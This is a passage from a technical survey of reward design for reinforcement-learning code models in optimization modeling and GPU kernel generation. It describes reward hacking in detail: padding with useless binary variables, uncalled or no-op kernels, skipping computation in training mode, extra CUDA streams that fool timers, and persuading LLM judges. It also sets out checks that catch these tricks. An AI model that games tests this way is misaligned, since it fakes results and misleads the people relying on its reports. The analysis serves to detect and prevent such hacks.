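If the plain model is right 60% of the time, the advanced one needs to be right more than 40% of the time. If the advanced model's code fails to run in one attempt out of ten, the threshold rises to about 43%.

Without the correctness gate, the threshold would be only p > q − 0.5. An advanced model that never gave the right answer would then earn more reward than the plain model on any problem the plain model solves less than half the time.

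Giving the bonus only for correct answers doesn't fully protect accuracy. If the plain model is right 90% of the time and the advanced one 65%, their average second-stage rewards are 3.30 and 3.45, so the reward favors the less accurate method. Chen and colleagues add the bonus only in the second stage, so that the policy first learns to write working models.

### What the SIRL ablation found

Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 synthetic problems, after discarding those that a larger model solved in eight of ten attempts. They compared the two-stage reward with a reward that never included the bonus and one that included it from the start. The table gives the share of problems that each trained model solved in a single attempt, with the equivalent number in brackets.

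| Training reward | NL4OPT (245 problems) | MAMO Easy (652) | MAMO Complex (211) | IndustryOR (100) | OptMATH (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 96.3% (236) | 90.0% (587) | 62.1% (131) | 33.0% (33) | 29.0% (56) |
| First-stage reward only | 96.7% (237) | 87.7% (572) | 55.0% (116) | 27.0% (27) | 26.9% (52) |
| Second-stage reward only | 92.2% (226) | 88.3% (576) | 58.3% (123) | 28.0% (28) | 31.1% (60) |

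The model trained with the two-stage reward solved 15 more problems on each MAMO set than the model trained without the bonus, 6 more on IndustryOR, 4 more on OptMATH and 1 fewer on NL4OPT. Using the bonus from the start gave the best result on OptMATH, the hardest set, but lost 11 problems on NL4OPT. This is consistent with an early bonus drawing the policy toward techniques that simple problems don't need. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their conference slides of December 2025.

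The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and each trained model answered each problem once, with some randomness in its wording. If every problem were an independent trial, chance would typically move a score by about 4 problems on NL4OPT, 7 on MAMO Complex and 6 on OptMATH. By that rough standard, gaps of 4 to 8 problems on OptMATH are little evidence of a real effect, and the 15 extra problems on MAMO Complex are suggestive. The loss on NL4OPT is the clearest of the three effects. These estimates don't include variation between repeated training runs.

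Most of SIRL's improvement also came from the ordinary parts of the reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 17.1% of MAMO Complex and 4.1% of OptMATH in a separate test. Training with the first-stage reward alone raised these scores to 55.0% and 26.9%.

It is also unclear whether the bonus worked by changing the policy's choice of technique. Chen and colleagues report accuracy but not how often each trained model used a binary variable. Many hard problems can't be solved correctly without one, so on those the bonus can't steer the policy away from a simpler correct solution. It still widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 2 to 3. SIRL's algorithm, REINFORCE++, compares outputs across a batch of different problems, so a larger gap gives these problems more weight in training. GRPO would cancel this effect by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group.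 The gains might therefore come from the extra weight on hard problems. Chen and colleagues could separate the two explanations by giving the extra 1 for every right answer on those problems, whatever the technique.

SIRL's second control on ambition is Partial KL, which applies the KL penalty to the mathematical model and the code but not to the reasoning before them, so that the policy can explore ideas without losing its ability to write valid code. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty completely, the share of OptMATH programs that ran fell from 88.1% to 72.5%, and accuracy fell from 29.0% to 27.5%. On the factory problem, the policy trained without a penalty represented each set-up cost by putting the condition "x > 0" inside the objective, which the solver's Python library doesn't accept. The Partial KL policy used binary variables correctly. These comparisons also come from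 single runs.

### Rewarding techniques that a problem doesn't need

SIRL's gate checks that the answer is right and that a technique is present, but not that the problem needed the technique. In the tire problem, a correct plain model gets a reward of 3.5. The policy could add a binary variable b and the constraint x ≤ 1000b. Since b isn't in the objective, the solver sets it to 1, the constraint has no effect, and the answer is still 26 trips. But the LP file now contains a binary variable and a Big-M constraint, so the reward rises to 4.5.

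This loophole is an inference from the reward's definition, and Chen and colleagues don't test whether their policy used it. If the policy did, the bonus would stop encouraging ambitious models. A padded plain model is right as often as an unpadded one, so its average reward is 1.5 + 3q. A properly advanced model averages 1.5 + 3p, so it has the higher average reward only when p > q, as it would without the bonus.

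Padding can make a formulation slower to solve, but *Solver-Informed RL* does not penalize this because it scores only the answer. *Strategy Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that a formulation should ideally be efficient to solve as well as correct. One unnecessary binary variable makes little difference to a small problem, but hundreds could slow a solver considerably.

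A designer could test for padding by deleting the binary variables and the constraints that contain them, then solving again. The tire problem's answer would stay at 26, so the program would earn no bonus. The factory problem's answer would fall from 37,000 to 32,000 yuan, because all production would move to the cheapest machine, whose capacity would no longer be limited. However, a policy could defeat this test by putting an unneeded binary variable in a constraint that the problem needs.

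A better check might use information that SIRL already collects. To find the right answer to each training problem, Chen and colleagues had a language model solve it under ten different prompts. They picked the solution that agreed best with the others on the answer, on whether to maximize or minimize, and on the numbers of binary and integer variables. A designer could store the agreed number of binary variables and give the bonus only when that number is above zero. The padded tire model would then get no bonus, but the check would fail wherever the reference solutions used unnecessary variables.

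The gate also checks correctness only by comparing a single number. In the tire problem, a model that omits the $22,000 budget still gives an optimum of 26 trips, but its solver might choose 13 plane trips and 13 truck trips, which cost $22,100. The program would receive the full reward for an invalid plan. *Draft-and-Audit Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling* calls formulations that run but give invalid results silent modeling failures. In its method, the policy drafts a program and then revises it, and only the result of running the revised version is rewarded. This removes any incentive to pad, but a reward that relies on the final number can still miss an error like the omitted budget.

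### A learned reward for the structure of GPU code

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) used measured speed to learn how much a program's features are worth, whereas SIRL's designers chose which techniques to reward and gave them all the same bonus. The paper's system, CUDAPERF, trains Qwen-3-32B to translate ordinary C or PyTorch programs into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs.

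The structural part of the reward starts with a program that searches the generated source code for patterns and produces eleven numbers. Some are simple counts, such as the number of kernels or of instructions that make threads wait for each other. (A thread is one of the many parallel strands of work on a GPU, and threads run in groups called blocks.) Others are scores based on rules of thumb:

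- Memory coalescing means that neighboring threads read neighboring addresses, which lets the hardware fetch the data together. The score is 1 for adjacent addresses, 0.4 if threads skip every second address, and −0.5 if the gaps are wider than four.
- Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations per memory access. The program estimates it by counting arithmetic operators and array accesses in the source.
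- Occupancy means how fully the program uses the GPU's capacity for running threads. The program estimates it from the block size, giving 1 for blocks of 128 to 256 threads and −0.3 for very small or very large blocks.

A small neural network, the ranker, turns these numbers into one structural score. Mahmud and colleagues trained it on pairs of CUDA programs for the same task, one from the fastest quarter and one from the slowest. If the faster program scores s⁺ and the slower one s⁻, the training loss is

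log(1 + exp(−(s⁺ − s⁻)))

which falls as the faster program's lead grows. The ranker therefore learns which combinations of features tend to go with speed.

The rest of the reward comes from running the program. A program that doesn't compile gets −3. One that compiles but fails some tests gets −2 times the share of tests it fails. A program that passes every test gets the base-2 logarithm of its speedup, limited to between −0.5 and 4, so doubling the speed gives 1 and a 16-fold speedup gives the maximum. Mahmud and colleagues then subtract a stability penalty of half the coefficient of variation of the running times (their standard deviation divided by their mean). If the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, the penalty is 0.05, which is equivalent to the program taking about 3.5% longer to run.

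Mahmud and colleagues add the structural score to this total unweighted, whether or not the kernel is correct. A kernel that fails one of five tests gets −0.4 from the tests, while a correct kernel that is only as fast as the original program gets 0. The failing kernel therefore earns the higher reward if its structural score is more than 0.4 above the correct kernel's. If the correct kernel is twice as fast as the original, the difference must be more than 1.4. How often failing kernels earn more than correct ones depends on the range of the ranker's scores, which its training loss doesn't fix and which Mahmud and colleagues don't report.

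Even without the structural score, an incorrect program sometimes gets a higher reward than a correct one. A correct kernel that runs at less than about 76% of the original's speed gets a reward below −0.4, which is lower than the reward for the kernel that fails one test in five.

### What the CUDA ablation found

Mahmud and colleagues trained versions of the model with only one part of the reward and tested them on three sets of tasks. Speedups are geometric means, and the models had five attempts at each task. The first row shows Qwen-3-32B without this training.

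| Training reward | Their own C tasks: correct / speedup | BabelTower (C): correct / speedup | KernelBench (PyTorch): correct / speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% / 6.2x | 86% / 4.92x | 56% / 0.53x |
| Structural score only | 75% / 6.9x | 81% / 4.6x | 76% / 3.7x |
| Tests and speed only | 81% / 9.3x | 87% / 6.1x | 84% / 4.3x |
| Both | 89% / 11.02x | 94% / 9.02x | 93% / 6.41x |

Adding the structural score to a reward based on tests and speed improved correctness and speed on every set. On KernelBench, the gain in correctness is about 22 more tasks solved out of 250. The gains are larger and more consistent than SIRL's, although Mahmud and colleagues don't report repeated training runs either.

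The structural score was a poor substitute for running the program. On BabelTower, training on this score alone left the model slightly less accurate and slower than no training. On KernelBench, it raised correctness from 56% to 76%, but the score doesn't measure whether a program works, so something else probably helped. During training, CUDAPERF revises each program up to five times, and before each revision it shows the policy any compiler errors and failed tests, the measured speed, and the structural features. Mahmud and colleagues describe their ablation as switching off part of the reward, not this feedback, so the policy may have learned from the errors it saw.

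As with pass@k, allowing five attempts favors ambitious programs. With a single attempt, the full system wrote correct programs for 55% of KernelBench tasks and 76% of BabelTower tasks. An earlier translation model, QiMeng-MuPa, reached 82% on BabelTower with one attempt, but its speedup was only 1.2x, compared with 2.5x for CUDAPERF. Mahmud and colleagues give no single-attempt results for the ablation, so it is unknown whether the structural score helps when only one attempt is allowed.

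The features look easy to fake. Suppose a kernel makes two badly spaced memory accesses, for a coalescing score of −0.5. Adding six pointless reads from adjacent addresses would raise the average to 0.625. Compilers often remove calculations whose results are never used, so the padding might not slow the program down. A policy could also add arithmetic to raise the apparent intensity, or choose a block size of 128 whether or not it suits the task. The ranker might penalize some of these changes, since its inputs include the total numbers of operations and memory accesses. But it was trained on programs that weren't written to exploit it, and CUDAPERF uses no KL penalty to keep the policy close to such programs. The policy also receives its feature values before each revision, which would make tricks that raise the reward easier to find.

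Mahmud and colleagues don't test for faked features, so this too is an inference. The speed reward gives some protection, because a trick that slows a correct program lowers that reward. A more certain limitation is that the features encode rules of thumb with exceptions. Mahmud and colleagues themselves cite Vasily Volkov's 2010 conference talk *Better Performance at Lower Occupancy*, and they acknowledge that their reward design may keep the policy from finding optimizations beyond the patterns it has observed.

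### Detecting a technique by pattern, profiler or judge

Searching source code for patterns takes little computation and works even on programs that don't run, but it can count code that does nothing. COBALT, discussed below under partial credit, rewards even more superficial features: the length of the reasoning and the presence of certain keywords. SIRL's check is harder to exploit because the LP file shows the optimization model that the code actually built. A comment that mentions Big-M earns no bonus, and neither does a binary variable in code that never runs. The policy has to put the technique into the final optimization model, though the technique need not be useful there.

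A profiler measures what the hardware does while a program runs, such as how much data moves through memory and how busy the processors are, and can show whether an optimization had any effect. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) uses profiling to discourage lazy optimization, including changes that make no difference to the total running time. It takes its reward from Dr. Kernel, whose profiling reward is covered in the next group of experiments, and during training it prioritizes kernels that affect the whole program's speed. Profiling requires a working program and suitable hardware, and a policy could still exploit a badly chosen measure. For example, if the policy were rewarded for keeping the processors busy, it could earn the reward by doing useless arithmetic.

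Designers can also give the policy a profiler's measurements without including them in the reward. *CUDA-L2* (2025) does this for matrix multiplication. Its policy receives measurements of memory traffic, processor use and other hardware behavior, but the reward is the speedup minus penalties for numerical error and code length. The policy can use the measurements to find a better technique, but inflating them does not increase the reward. The length penalty also discourages padding the code.

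*CUDA Agent* (2026) likewise rewards reaching set levels of measured speed, whatever technique the program uses. Mahmud and colleagues found CUDAPERF faster on KernelBench, with a speedup of 6.41x against 3.09x for CUDA Agent, but the two systems differ in much more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that rewarding structure is better. Rewarding only speed doesn't prevent cheating either. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports a policy that created extra CUDA streams, which are separate queues of GPU work, so that the timer recorded an 18-fold speedup when the computation was no faster.

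A judging model could in principle determine whether the problem needed the technique, which patterns and profilers do not show. In the tire problem, it could detect that the binary variable has no purpose and withhold the bonus. SIRL uses a judging model only to check that its synthetic training problems are realistic and consistent, at a stage when no policy can gain reward by misleading it. Using one to award the bonus would require judging 1,024 outputs for each batch of 128 problems. The policy could also earn more reward by persuading the judge, perhaps with a confident comment about why the extra variable is essential. It would be safer to keep the solver's checks as a gate and use the judge only to decide whether a correct program deserves the bonus.

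## Experiments on discouraging trivial GPU programs

A technique bonus raises the reward for ambitious programs but leaves the reward for trivial ones unchanged. Designers can also discourage trivial programs by giving them relatively less reward, dropping them from training or counting them as failures. Researchers have tried all three on GPU kernels, where a program can call PyTorch's own library for the hard computation and still pass every test.

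### Lazy optimization

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to write kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language that resembles Python. They call it "lazy optimization" when a model writes a correct kernel that replaces a trivial part of a program and so brings no meaningful speedup. In their example, the model wrote a kernel for a single summation and left the other operations to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. A speedup of 1.2 requires cutting the reference program's running time by a sixth, and rewriting such a small operation cannot achieve that.

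In a contrasting program, the model fused most of the operations. Fusing means one kernel carries out several steps in a row without writing each intermediate result to memory and reading it back. The model's own kernels accounted for 86.15% of that program's GPU time.

The problem showed up in the training curves. On KernelBench's Level 2, the 100 tasks that combine a few operations, Fast@1 kept rising, but Fast@1.2 stalled after about 100 training steps. The policy was learning to write more kernels that barely beat PyTorch. The reward already included speed:

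R = C + C·min(speedup, 3)

Here C is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for an incorrect one. The cap of 3 limits the damage from freak timings.

Before this training, the models imitated 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels. During reinforcement learning, the policy had three turns at each task. After each turn, a testing system called KernelGym ran the kernel and returned either the errors or the measured speed and a breakdown of where the time went. Each turn earned its own reward, and the update also credited it with the rewards of later turns.

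### Unstable training or the wrong objective

Liu and colleagues tested two explanations for the stall. The first was unstable training. Systems of this kind generate text with one program and compute the training updates with another, and small numerical differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Liu and colleagues discarded every sample whose typical ratio between the two probabilities fell outside 0.999 to 1.001, or in which any single token's ratio fell below 0.0001. Training became visibly steadier, but Fast@1.2 peaked no higher than before.

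The remaining factor was the objective. Suppose a correct trivial kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed gets a reward of 2.0, a correct fused kernel that runs 1.2 times as fast gets 2.2, and a failure gets 0. By the break-even rule, the fused attempt must succeed at least 2.0/2.2 = 91% as often as the trivial one. If the policy gets trivial kernels right 90% of the time, it must get fused ones right about 82% of the time to match their average reward.

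This arithmetic applies to the updates more directly than it would under standard GRPO. Liu and colleagues compare each rollout's return with the average of the other rollouts for the same task, and their formula doesn't divide by the group's spread, so the size of a reward difference still affects the update. Leaving a rollout out of its own average also avoids shrinking its advantage, which would otherwise fall by a sixteenth in a full group of 16 and by half when only two valid rollouts remain. With this change, Fast@1 kept improving, whereas a comparison run with GRPO levelled off after roughly 200 steps.

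### Rewarding a kernel's share of the running time

The new objective adds a profiling ratio, PR, which is the share of the program's total GPU time that the model's own kernels take up:

PR = time in generated kernels / total GPU time

R = C + C·min(speedup, 3) + C·PR

The lazy kernel's PR is 0.00014, so its reward stays at 2.0. If the fused kernel has a PR of 0.8615, its reward rises from 2.2 to about 3.06. The fused kernel then has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than about 65% as often as the lazy one.

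The effect is larger over three turns. A policy that submits a lazy kernel every time earns 6.0. A policy that fails on the first turn, repairs the kernel using the error message, and then submits the fused version twice earns 4.4 without the profiling term and 6.1 with it. The term therefore makes up for the reward lost on one failed turn, if the repair works.

Liu and colleagues combined the new reward with a filter on the training data, profiling-based rejection sampling. It keeps each sample with probability

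clip((PR − 0.3)/0.1, 0, 1)

where "clip" means that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The filter always drops a kernel with a PR below 0.3, keeps half of those at 0.35 and keeps every one above 0.4. A dropped kernel has no influence on the update. The policy thus stops learning from lazy kernels, but it doesn't learn to rank them below failures, as it would if the designer gave them a large penalty.

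A simpler filter that kept every sample at or above 0.3 gave worse results than the gradual filter, but better results than training without the profiling reward and filter. Liu and colleagues say the gradual filter did better because it keeps weaker samples that a sharp cutoff would discard. That explanation doesn't fit their formula, which makes the gradual filter stricter. It drops some samples between 0.3 and 0.4, while the sharp cutoff keeps them all.

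### When the profiling term favors slower code

Liu and colleagues argue that rewarding PR does no harm, even though it measures how much time the model's kernels take and the aim is to save time. Since PR cannot exceed 1, they expect the speedup term to dominate and to keep the policy from increasing coverage by writing inefficient code.

Their reward formula bears this out in one case but not in another. Let R₀ be the reference program's running time, g the time in the model's own kernels and l the time in the library code that remains. If these kernels run one after another and account for the whole running time, then below the cap

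speedup + PR = R₀/(g + l) + g/(g + l) = (R₀ + g)/(g + l)

If the remaining library code takes less time than the whole reference, this sum falls as g rises, so making the same kernel slower always lowers its reward, as they expect.

The argument fails when the model's own code replaces library code, because l then shrinks as g grows. The reward can then rise even if the program becomes slower. A program that does everything in its own kernels has a PR of 1, so at 0.9 times the reference's speed it earns 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9, while the lazy program at full speed earns 2.0. The first program would earn 2.1 even at a tenth of the reference's speed.

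Suppose the model leaves all the work to PyTorch and adds a useless kernel that runs for two-thirds as long as the reference. The speedup is 0.6 and the PR is 0.4, so the reward is 2.0, the same as for the lazy kernel. But the filter would drop the lazy kernel and keep this one.

These are calculations from the formula, not experimental results. Liu and colleagues report no useless kernels of this kind, and Fast@1 and Fast@1.2 both ended well above their starting values, so slower code can't have completely replaced faster code. They don't report the share of correct kernels that ran slower than PyTorch, so we can't tell how often the policy made this trade.

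### What the new objective achieved

The table gives Liu and colleagues' Level 2 results. The last column is the difference between the two scores, which equals the share of kernels that beat PyTorch by less than 20%.

| Model | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Faster by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
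| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

The 8B model's Fast@1.2 rose from 5.6% to 20.0%, and the 14B model came close to two much larger commercial models from 2025. This gain came from the whole method, including the three turns, the new advantage formula and the stability filter. Liu and colleagues show the separate contribution of the profiling reward and filter only in training curves, where Fast@1.2 rises well above its earlier ceiling. They report no repeated runs.

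Small gains also remained common. The share of kernels that beat PyTorch by less than 20% grew from 3.2% to 26.0%, more than the share that beat it by a wider margin, though some of these kernels may not be lazy.

Most of the larger speedups were no better than what a user could get by turning on torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. Against compiled references, Dr. Kernel-14B still had a Level 2 Fast@1 of 23.5%, but its Fast@1.2 was only 1.9%, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5 and 3.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues point out that lazy changes seldom beat a compiled reference, which makes Fast@1 a more meaningful score in that setting.

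### Kernels that never run

Liu and colleagues describe a program that did less than a lazy kernel, which does some of the work. The model wrote a Triton kernel for layer normalization, a standard step in neural networks, but never called it. The program also checked whether PyTorch was in training mode, which is the default, and if so skipped the real computation, so the timer recorded a large speedup.

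To catch trivial programs, KernelGym records which Triton kernels the GPU launches, with the program in training mode and again in evaluation mode. If no Triton kernel runs, KernelGym marks the program incorrect and gives it no reward. When Liu and colleagues turned this check off during training but kept it for evaluation, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps. With the check on, the share of Level 2 programs that ran no Triton kernel fell from about 20% to about 3% as they trained the 14B model.

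How much a check of this kind catches depends on how the model fakes its kernel. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, list six kinds of fake that they observed:

- The program calls the library operation and contains no kernel of its own.
- It defines a kernel but never calls it.
- It calls the kernel only under a condition that never holds.
- It does the work with the library and passes the result through a kernel that merely copies it.
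- It uses a kernel to add zeros or multiply by ones.
- It runs a real kernel and ignores the output.

A record of kernel launches exposes the first three. The last three pass this check because they do launch a kernel. The profiling filter would usually drop the copying and zero-adding kernels because they take little time, but the model can make a kernel with an ignored output run long enough to pass.

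Tehrani and colleagues instead analyze the code without running it, and give zero reward unless the program's starting point leads to at least one kernel. This analysis misses a kernel behind a condition that never holds, because the code still contains the call. They therefore ask a second model, GPT-5, to look for all six kinds and for new ones. This second check can identify pointless kernels that a launch record would miss, but it relies on a model's opinion.

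Blocking fake kernels doesn't by itself make the real ones fast. After Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 with these checks, it wrote correct kernels for 77.0% of tasks in a single attempt, up from 43.7%. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this modest gain partly to their reward, which they hadn't tuned strongly for speed.

### AutoTriton and the reward for correctness alone

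In *AUTOTRITON*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with no reward for speed. A program earned 1 if it passed the tests and a rule-based check recognized it as Triton code, and 0 otherwise. They also trained a version without the Triton check, which is one of the few direct tests of rewarding only whether a program passes its tests. They counted the programs that lacked the marker every Triton kernel needs, on Level 1 of KernelBench and on TritonBench-T, a set of tasks modelled on PyTorch functions.

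| Training | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 4 | 4 |
| Then reinforcement learning, tests only | 25 | 18 |
| Then reinforcement learning, tests and Triton rule | 6 | 5 |

The model learned to write Triton from the supervised examples. When it was then rewarded only for passing tests, it learned not to use Triton on a quarter of the Level 1 tasks, as the theory predicts when the easy program and the intended one earn the same reward. The rule prevented almost all of this.

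But the rule requires only that a kernel appear in the code. Given a convolution (which slides a small grid of weights across an image or other array) followed by two simple operations, the model would write a kernel for the simple ones and leave the convolution, usually by far the slowest step, to PyTorch. Or it would write a kernel and never call it. Li and colleagues report that such programs were very common in all the models they tested. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs were hacks, compared with 1.7% for Dr. Kernel-14B.

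In the tests by Liu and colleagues, AutoTriton reached 30.6% Fast@1 on Level 2 but only 9.2% Fast@1.2. About 70% of its kernels that beat PyTorch were therefore less than 20% faster, compared with 48% for Dr. Kernel-14B. The two systems differ in their starting models, training data and number of turns, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rewards. Li and colleagues name the lack of any reward for speed as their main limitation.

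### MusaCoder and the ban on library code

Moore Threads, which makes its own GPUs, took the strictest approach. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) require the model to write native kernels, meaning that its own code must do all the computation. The code may use PyTorch only for operations such as creating, copying and reshaping arrays. A program that calls PyTorch for a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a sum counts as cheating, even if its output is right. The team checks for such calls in the code and in a record of what the program does when it runs.

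| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't compile, crashes or fails every test | −1 |
| Calls a forbidden library operation | −1 |
| Passes some of the tests | between −0.5 and 0 |
| Passes every test with native code | 1, plus a capped bonus for any speedup above 1 |

Under the ban, calling the library always earns −1, so a harsh penalty for failure no longer favors this safe method as it usually would. A native attempt that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails outright earns at least −1 + 2p on average, which is better than a library call whenever p is above zero.

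The drawback is that on a hard task every rollout may earn −1, and then the policy learns nothing from the group. Late in training, Cheng and colleagues therefore turn some of the tasks on which every attempt failed into repair exercises, each presented with one failed program and its error message. Removing this step lowered the share of tasks that the 27-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts from 93.2% to 88.6%.

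The ban also allows a different trivial solution, which is to write a correct but slow native kernel. Such a kernel gets a reward of 1 whether it matches PyTorch's speed or takes ten times as long, because the speed bonus starts only above a speedup of 1. The results fit that incentive but don't prove that it caused them. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote correct native kernels in 88.6% of attempts, but only 15.0% of attempts beat ordinary PyTorch by more than 10%, and 9.2% beat torch.compile by that margin. So about five in six of its correct kernels were slower than ordinary PyTorch or no more than 10% faster. Under the same rules, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct kernels in 77.3% of attempts, and 11.8% of attempts beat ordinary PyTorch by more than 10%.

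A second rule deals with implausibly large speedups. Cheng and colleagues treat any program whose speedup exceeds a set limit as cheating, whereas Liu and colleagues cap the rewarded speedup at 3. The ReLU hack, with its reported 374x speedup, would receive a reward of −1 under the first rule. Under the second, it would receive the same speed reward as a real 3x speedup if it passed the other checks. However, the first rule would also treat a real speedup above the limit as cheating.

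### When a library call is the best answer

On NVIDIA hardware, PyTorch calls the cuDNN library for convolutions, which NVIDIA's engineers have spent years tuning. The 8B model of Liu and colleagues left the convolution to cuDNN in its fused program with a PR of 86.15%. During training, the model had attempted convolutions in Triton but had difficulty matching cuDNN, and it concentrated on fusing the other steps. An expert might well make the same choice, but this program would earn −1 under the *MusaCoder* rules.

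An invented task shows how the rewards differ. Suppose the reference takes 10 ms, with 7 ms spent on a convolution and 3 ms on several small operations. The model can fuse the small operations into a kernel that takes 1.5 ms, but the convolution it writes takes 10 ms. All four programs below give the right output.

| Program | Running time | AutoTriton | Dr. Kernel without PR | Dr. Kernel with PR | MusaCoder |
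|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 10 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Own kernel for one tiny operation | 10 ms | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1 |
| Fused small operations, library convolution | 8.5 ms | 1 | 2.18 | 2.35 | −1 |
| Own kernels for everything | 11.5 ms | 1 | 1.87 | 2.87 | 1 |

The third program is the fastest, but it earns the highest reward only when the profiling term is left out. With that term, the slowest program earns the most. The sampling filter makes this worse because it would always drop the fastest program, whose PR is 0.18. In the real example, the fused kernels took up most of the running time, so the profiling reward penalized the library call only slightly. The penalty grows with the library operation's share of the running time.

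Whether this counts against a ban depends on the designer's goal. Cheng and colleagues want a model that can write kernels for new operations and new chips, which may not have tuned libraries yet. Library calls don't help there, and a policy that can always use them may never learn to write a convolution. If the designer only wants a program to run faster on an NVIDIA GPU, the ban may rule out the best answer.

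It is unknown how much a ban on library calls slows the resulting programs in practice. Cheng and colleagues removed five other parts of their training one at a time, but did not remove the ban. A direct test would be to train two policies that are identical except for the ban, then time the programs each writes when library calls are allowed.

Instead of using a ban, a designer could reward only the speedup above 1. In the invented task, the third program would then receive 0.18 and the other three nothing, which is the right order. But very few programs beat the reference early in training, so the policy would learn nothing from most groups.

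## Experiments on how much to pay for speed

Designers convert running time into a reward in several ways, and their choice affects how much risk the policy takes. The larger the reward for a tenfold speedup, the more failed attempts it makes up for.

### What five curves pay for the same gain

Suppose a policy can raise a program's speedup from 1.0 to 1.2, or from 2 to 10. The table shows the extra reward for each improvement under five reward curves. The last two columns show how often the faster program must work for its average reward to match the slower program's, assuming the slower program always works and failure gets a reward of 0.

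| Curve | Reward for 1.0 to 1.2 | Reward for 2 to 10 | Success rate needed at 1.2 | Success rate needed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 0.20 | 8.00 | 83% | 20% |
| Ratio clipped at 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 83% | 67% |
| Base-2 logarithm | 0.26 | 2.32 | above 0% | 30% |
| Milestones | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Rank among human programs | 0.15 | 0.05 | 77% | 95% |

The milestone row uses the values from CUDA Agent, described below, and an assumed 1.5x speedup over the reference from PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. In the rank row, the reward is the share of human programs that the new program beats, which is assumed to be 50% at a speedup of 1.0, 65% at 1.2, 95% at 2 and 100% at 10.

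The raw ratio rewards the second step 40 times as much as the first. This encourages the policy to take risks for huge speedups and gives it little incentive to turn a program slightly slower than the reference into one slightly faster. The raw ratio also gives the largest rewards to timing errors and hacks, including a reward of 374 that the ReLU hack would receive.

Clipping the ratio, as Dr. Kernel does at 3, limits that damage but removes any incentive to exceed that limit. The logarithm adds the same reward for every doubling, so it still rewards large speedups without letting them dominate. However, a program that only matches the reference gets 0, the same as a failure in this example. CUDAPERF, the system with the structural reward, avoids this by giving most failures a negative reward, which also makes the policy more cautious.

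Milestone rewards encourage small, reliable improvements over each baseline and give no extra reward for going further. With rank-based rewards, the reward for a given speedup depends on the problem. If most human programs run at nearly the same speed, a 20% gain may overtake half of them, but if humans have already found a much better algorithm, the same gain may overtake none.

### Milestones against raw speedup

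*CUDA Agent* compared two of these curves directly. It trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters, to write a kernel, test it and revise it over as many as 150 turns. The reward for the result was:

- −1 if the kernel was incorrect
- 1 if it was correct
- 2 if it also took over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch
- 3 if it took over 5% less time than both ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile

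The 5% margin is a speedup of about 1.053, so a small timing error usually can't make a copy of the reference reach a milestone. In the comparison run, the reward for a correct kernel was its raw speedup over torch.compile, and the reward for an incorrect one was still −1. The table shows results on KernelBench's 250 tasks, counting the best kernel from each attempt. Average speedups are geometric means over correct kernels.

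| Reward | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Faster than torch.compile | Average speedup over PyTorch | Average speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70x | 1.25x |
| Milestones | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60x | 2.11x |

The two rewards produced similar correctness, but the milestones produced much faster kernels. The largest difference was in the share of kernels that beat torch.compile, which the break-even rule may explain. Suppose a kernel easily beats ordinary PyTorch but reaches only 0.95 times the speed of torch.compile, and a riskier version would reach 1.10. Under the raw ratio, the riskier version has to succeed 93% as often as the safer one to be worth trying. Under the milestones, which add a full point for passing torch.compile, it has to succeed only 75% as often.

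The average speedup also rose, which is more surprising because the milestones give no extra reward for beating torch.compile by more than 5%. This is possibly because the techniques needed to beat the compiler on hard tasks produce large gains on easier ones. *CUDA Agent* attributes the result to noise and to differences between tasks. Some operations are much easier to speed up than others, so raw speedup is a poor measure of kernel quality.

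Comparing the rewards by geometric mean speedup also favors the milestones. Two kernels with speedups of 10 and 0.5 earn a total of 10.5 under the raw ratio, while two with speedups of 2.5 earn only 5, yet the first pair has the lower geometric mean, 2.24 against 2.5. A policy that maximized the raw ratio could therefore do worse in the table. The difference in the share of kernels faster than torch.compile is still large, but *CUDA Agent* reports no repeated runs. Unlike the raw ratio, the milestones also have a ceiling, a second baseline and discrete steps, and a clipped ratio or a logarithm might have narrowed the gap.

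### Why rewarding running time directly failed

Chambon and colleagues compared many more rewards on competitive programming problems. Their models read a problem and wrote one Python program, which they could not run or revise. The team trained the models on 1,000 problems and tested them on 302 others. For every problem, it had measured the running times of human solutions. The main score was the share of attempts that were correct and ranked in the fastest half of the human solutions to the same problem.

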